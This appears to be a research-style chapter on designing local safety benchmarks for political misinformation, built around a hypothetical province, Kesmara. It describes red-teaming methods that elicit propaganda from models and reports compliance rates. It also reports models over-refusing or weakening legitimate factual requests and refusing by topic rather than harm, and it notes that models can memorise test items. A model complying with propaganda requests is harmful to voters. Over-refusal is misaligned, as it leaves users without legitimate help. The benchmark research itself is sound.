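In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) collected false claims that fact-checkers had examined in India and the United States, in two languages for each country. The people named most often were nearly all political figures, and the Indian and American lists had no names in common. Within each country, the lists for the two languages were very similar. An American test would therefore cover the wrong people in India, whether it was used in English or translated into Hindi.

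Replacing the names in an existing test with local ones isn't enough. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that safety filters worked well on requests that mentioned Southeast Asian festivals, landmarks or public figures if the intent was clear, but did worse on items that required knowledge of local norms.

A narrow definition of harm can also exclude harmful narratives. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) gives an example definition of political misinformation that covers "fake controversies associated with prominent political figures". "A clean river by spring" mentions no politician and makes no accusation, so testers who used that definition in Kesmara would miss it.

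### Native writers in Southeast Asia and Albania

Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 native speakers of seven languages, including Burmese, Thai and Malay. The speakers chose local topics and wrote a safe and a harmful request about the same subject, in English and in their own language. The instructions they received listed political sensitivities as a possible topic and false information about voting as a possible harm.

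Another part of the test covers things that people in each country shouldn't do under local norms. GPT-4o answered requests that promoted these things, and native speakers labelled the requests and the responses. The team scored filters by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a filter that ranks every harmful item above every safe one. For requests, the average score was about 36 points lower than on a translated general test. Much of that drop may come from a difference in the share of harmful items, which affects this score. A filter that guessed would score about 58 on the general requests and 22 on those about local norms, which is also a drop of 36 points. The results for responses are better evidence that filters do worse on local norms, because the average score fell by 21 points even though the share that counted as harmful was similar in both sets (42% and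 38%).

The team published no separate score for politics, and its labels suggest that one would be hard to interpret. Annotators disagreed about criticism of Thailand's royal family, so the team added a "sensitive" label for such cases. The three filters it examined usually rated sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful. In the Myanmar data, annotators gave a harmful label to a request for a blog post arguing that people may criticise Buddhism. Many readers would call that post legitimate speech, especially in a country where Buddhist nationalists campaign against Muslims. Native writers may therefore enforce local taboos as well as recognise them.

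*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 short prompts that native speakers wrote directly in Albanian. The 11 categories include racist content (362 prompts) and radicalisation (227), but none covers elections or misinformation. The collection has no legitimate counterparts to the harmful requests, so it can't be used to measure false refusals. Zaghouani and colleagues report no results for any model. They used only Standard Albanian and warn that harmful slang often appears in dialect. A political version would also need separate editions for Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia, where Albanian speakers have different parties and grievances.

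### Six regional teams in Asia

For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) worked with teams in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The teams wrote short questions in English about local laws, taboos and tensions, and paired each with a picture. One question shows a clock and asks whether to give it to someone, which seems harmless unless you know that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Human translators then adapted the questions to local languages, adjusting idioms and levels of politeness, which brought the collection to 6,448 prompts.

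Starting in English makes places easier to compare, but someone writing in English may never think of a pun that exists only in Kesmaran. The South Korean team partly avoided this problem by rewriting 150 prompts to use situations and vocabulary Koreans would recognise.

The team tested three unnamed open-weight models, which gave culturally inappropriate responses most often in two categories: tensions between communities or over history, and nuances of language or dialect. The Kesmaran slogan would belong to both. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from judge models and covers only a small part of the collection. The choice of human raters could also skew results on communal tensions. All eight raters for Hindi and Tamil in India were Hindu, and the raters in Singapore worked in Malay and Tamil groups that left out the Chinese majority.

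### From 9,815 fact-checks to 501 narratives

Cuevas and colleagues propose a method called Anecdoctoring, which builds test requests from fact-checks that local experts have already done. They used 6,536 fact-checks from India and 3,279 from the United States, all from 2022 to 2024. A program grouped similar claims and discarded isolated ones, which left 501 narratives. GPT-4o then summarised each narrative as a graph linking people, places and events. One American graph linked the COVID-19 vaccine, at its centre, to celebrities whose deaths people had falsely blamed on it. GPT-4o wrote one test request from each graph, and a team member who knew the country checked it.

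GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 90% of these requests, GPT-4o mini to 97%, Llama 3.1 70B to 79%, and Llama 3.1 8B to 31%, an average of 74%. The average was 60% for requests built from single claims. GPT-4o wrote the requests, so they had already passed its safeguards once, and its rate is probably too high. All four models date from 2024.

The overall rates were similar in both countries, but the models refused different things. They often refused narratives about public health in both places. For the United States, they also refused some stories about wars and public figures, while for India they mostly refused religious and ethno-nationalist narratives and claims about leading politicians. A developer who looked only at the average would not know which local conflicts the safeguards covered.

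The method could use fact-checks from more than 70 countries, but Kesmara would not be one of them. Even if Kesmara had a local fact-checker, the method would discard the warehouse rumour until it had spread in several versions. It would also miss the Harvest Party's posts about the 1931 massacre, because the names in them are accurate and the method excludes claims that fact-checkers rate as true. Testers could instead start from the records of Kesmaran journalists or Ruvani organisations.

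### How reliable are judge models?

GPT-4o also scored the responses in the anecdoctoring study, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 and 5 counted as harmful. Four members of the team, two for each country, scored 200 of the responses themselves. They measured agreement between the judge and each pair of coders with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.962 for the United States and 0.650 for India.

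The gap came from one of the two Indian coders, who was less willing to call responses harmful. The other agreed perfectly with GPT-4o. When the team also counted a score of 3 as harmful, kappa for India rose to 0.985. The first coder had apparently given a 3 to responses that the others rated 4 or 5, so the disagreement was mostly about the threshold for harm. Cuevas and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable enough judge. But their scale describes a 3 as neutral or unobjectionable, so the lower cutoff is not a sensible definition of harm. With only two coders, nobody can tell whether the cautious one was unusual or judged as many Indian readers would.

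English and Hindi are also easy cases for a judge model. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared judge models with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The judges' and speakers' ratings had a correlation of 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for general language correctness, which is not statistically significant. The judges also ranked the old GPT-2 above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for language, while native speakers did the opposite. The study measured quality rather than safety, but a judge that doesn't notice bad Bashkir will probably miss coded insults too.

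Researchers often don't check an LLM judge in the settings where they most need to. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers on multilingual and low-resource settings. In eight of them, researchers never compared the judge with people or reference answers, and in three of those eight they used it on low-resource languages. In another paper, researchers built a judge for five languages but checked it against people only in English. One of the reviewed studies measured how consistent judges were across 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3.

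Using several judges does not solve the problem. In Pluralis, the combination of models missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found in responses from models with few violations. If a judge catches only 35% of violations and flags 10 of 100 responses, all correctly, the true number of violations is about 29 (10 / 0.35). Native speakers have to read a random sample of the responses a judge passed, as well as those it flagged, to estimate how many violations it misses.

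### Recognising harm or avoiding politics

A model that avoids politics altogether can score well on a test containing only harmful requests. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in July 2026 in *InfoOps Bench*. They asked 17 models, in English, for social media posts supporting claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. For comparison, they also used 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 well-documented facts critical of China. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of responses that kept or strengthened the claim.

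| Model | State-linked claims | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest to misuse, but it fell short on 30% of the uncontroversial facts because it added advice about journalism that the judge counted as weakening the claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with most of the propaganda and refused most of the facts critical of China, which suggests its responses depend more on the topic than on the harm.

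The uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, are much blander than propaganda, so a model could separate the two sets by tone alone. That is harder with matched pairs, in which a harmful and a legitimate request have nearly the same wording and subject.

### A test for Kesmara

A Kesmaran test could consist of 100 matched pairs of requests. In one pair, both requests are for a leaflet about the warehouse fire, but one leaflet would blame the Ruvani and the other would report the fire brigade's findings. Half of the pairs use narratives that Harvest Party supporters spread. The rest use narratives from their opponents, such as a story that every Kesmaran shares the guilt for 1958 or a false polling date for villages that vote Harvest. The even split lets the tester see whether a model refuses one side more readily, but it doesn't imply that both camps do equal harm.

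Testers write each pair in a local version, with Kesmaran names and coded expressions, and a generic version, which refers to "a minority" and states the harmful purpose openly. They run both versions in Kesmaran and in English, which makes 800 requests (100 pairs × 2 requests per pair × 2 versions × 2 languages).

Each local harmful request also has two probes, a prompt to restate the request and a question about the background fact. Each probe needs a new conversation, because a question about 1958 would hint at the slogan's history.

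The invented results below show how four models might do on the Kesmaran requests, out of 100 in each column. In this example, models that did not refuse a request never flagged its harmful meaning or asked about it.

| Model | Restated the request | Knew the fact | Refused harmful, local | Refused harmful, generic | Helped with legitimate, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 24 | 12 | 14 | 27 |
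| B | 95 | 18 | 12 | 91 | 93 |
| C | 96 | 89 | 12 | 15 | 94 |
| D | 96 | 90 | 12 | 92 | 93 |

All four models refused 12 of the local harmful requests, so a test that counted only refusals would rate them as equal. Model A has a comprehension failure, because it can't restate most of the requests. Model B has a knowledge failure, because it refuses requests it recognizes as harmful but can seldom explain what the local expressions mean. Model C has a refusal failure, because it interprets the requests correctly and has the relevant knowledge, yet complies even when the harmful purpose is explicit.

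Model D has the relevant facts and refuses open requests, but it often doesn't use those facts to refuse coded ones. It had the relevant fact for 90 requests and refused only 12, so in at least 78 cases it had the fact but didn't refuse. *XL-SafetyBench* found the same weakness with customs.

The English results help confirm the cause. If Model A did well on the same requests in English, its trouble would be with Kesmaran and not with the task.

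### What 12 refusals in 100 can establish

The 100 requests are a sample of all the harmful requests that Kesmarans might make, so the true refusal rate could differ from 12%. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of requests and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a model refuses 12 of 100 requests (*p* = 0.12, *n* = 100), the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. That is enough to reject a developer's claim that the model refuses most such requests, but not to rank it below another model that refused 20, whose interval runs from 13.3% to 28.9%. With 400 requests and the same refusal rate, the first interval would narrow to between 9.2% and 15.6%.

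Comparisons between the two camps are even less certain, because each has only 50 requests. If a model refused 3 requests from the Harvest side and 9 from the other, the difference could still be due to chance, so a tester should not accuse the model of political bias.

The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. If the 100 requests came from 10 narratives, with 10 versions of each, a model that missed one version would often miss the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between versions, the test would be worth only about 27 independent requests:

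100 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 27

The interval would then run from about 4% to 29%. Quelle and colleagues use each claim in four requests, and their intervals allow for this. For Kesmara, a new narrative would add more information than another version of an old one.

### Annotators who disagree, and the risks they take

Pluralis measured agreement among its raters on a scale similar to kappa's. Agreement was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, though different people rated the two sets. Low agreement can result from careless work or unclear instructions, but also from divisions within the community.

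When communities disagree, a Kesmaran test could report two scores for a model, one using Ruvani annotators' labels and one using other Kesmarans' labels. If the model scores 50 on the Ruvani labels and 80 on the others, readers can see that it agrees more with the other Kesmarans.

Labelling can also harm annotators. Tasawong and colleagues let their annotators opt out of material that upset them. The companies that recruited raters for Pluralis offered counselling, and one also limited screen time and rotated tasks. These measures help with distress but don't protect annotators from retaliation. A teacher who labelled the Harvest Party's slogan as a threat may have reason to fear for her job if the party wins.

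The survey of judge models advises researchers to document who their annotators are, but this documentation makes retaliation easier. Parrish and colleagues give the religions and home regions of groups of four Indian raters. In a province with several hundred Ruvani families, the same details could identify someone. The developer could publish only the number of annotators from each community and store the annotators' names outside Kesmara, separate from the labels.

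### Leaks, expiry and restricted release

Once a test's 100 requests are public, they can end up in training data. A model may then learn to refuse them without getting better at refusing similar ones. To check for this, testers can write 100 new requests of the same kind and difficulty after publication. If the model refuses 80 of the old requests and 45 of the new ones, it has probably memorised part of the test. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues keep the names of their judge models secret so that developers can't tune a model to score well with those judges.

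Political test items also go out of date. Quelle and colleagues sample 50 claims each week from a system that collects about a million articles and posts, so models are always tested on new material. Kesmara produces far too little material for that. Peters and colleagues tied their test to official voting guides, so testers can replace it when the next guide appears. A Kesmaran test could have a permanent part about 1958 and an election part with candidates, polling dates and current rumours. Testers should score the two parts separately, because an easier batch of rumours could otherwise look like progress.

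The harmful half of the test is also a collection of propaganda requests in Kesmaran, and the results show which requests work on which model. That is a strong reason not to publish everything. Zaghouani and colleagues share their prompts only on request, while Cuevas and colleagues published their code because they want other teams to test more places. But withholding a test also prevents outsiders from finding any bad labels in it.

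Testers in Kesmara could publish the design, the labelling rules, the legitimate requests and the scores, but share the harmful requests only with researchers vetted by an organisation outside the province. They could publish the false polling dates after the vote, when the dates can no longer stop anyone from voting. They would have to keep the requests about 1958 restricted, because the Harvest Party could reuse them in the next election.
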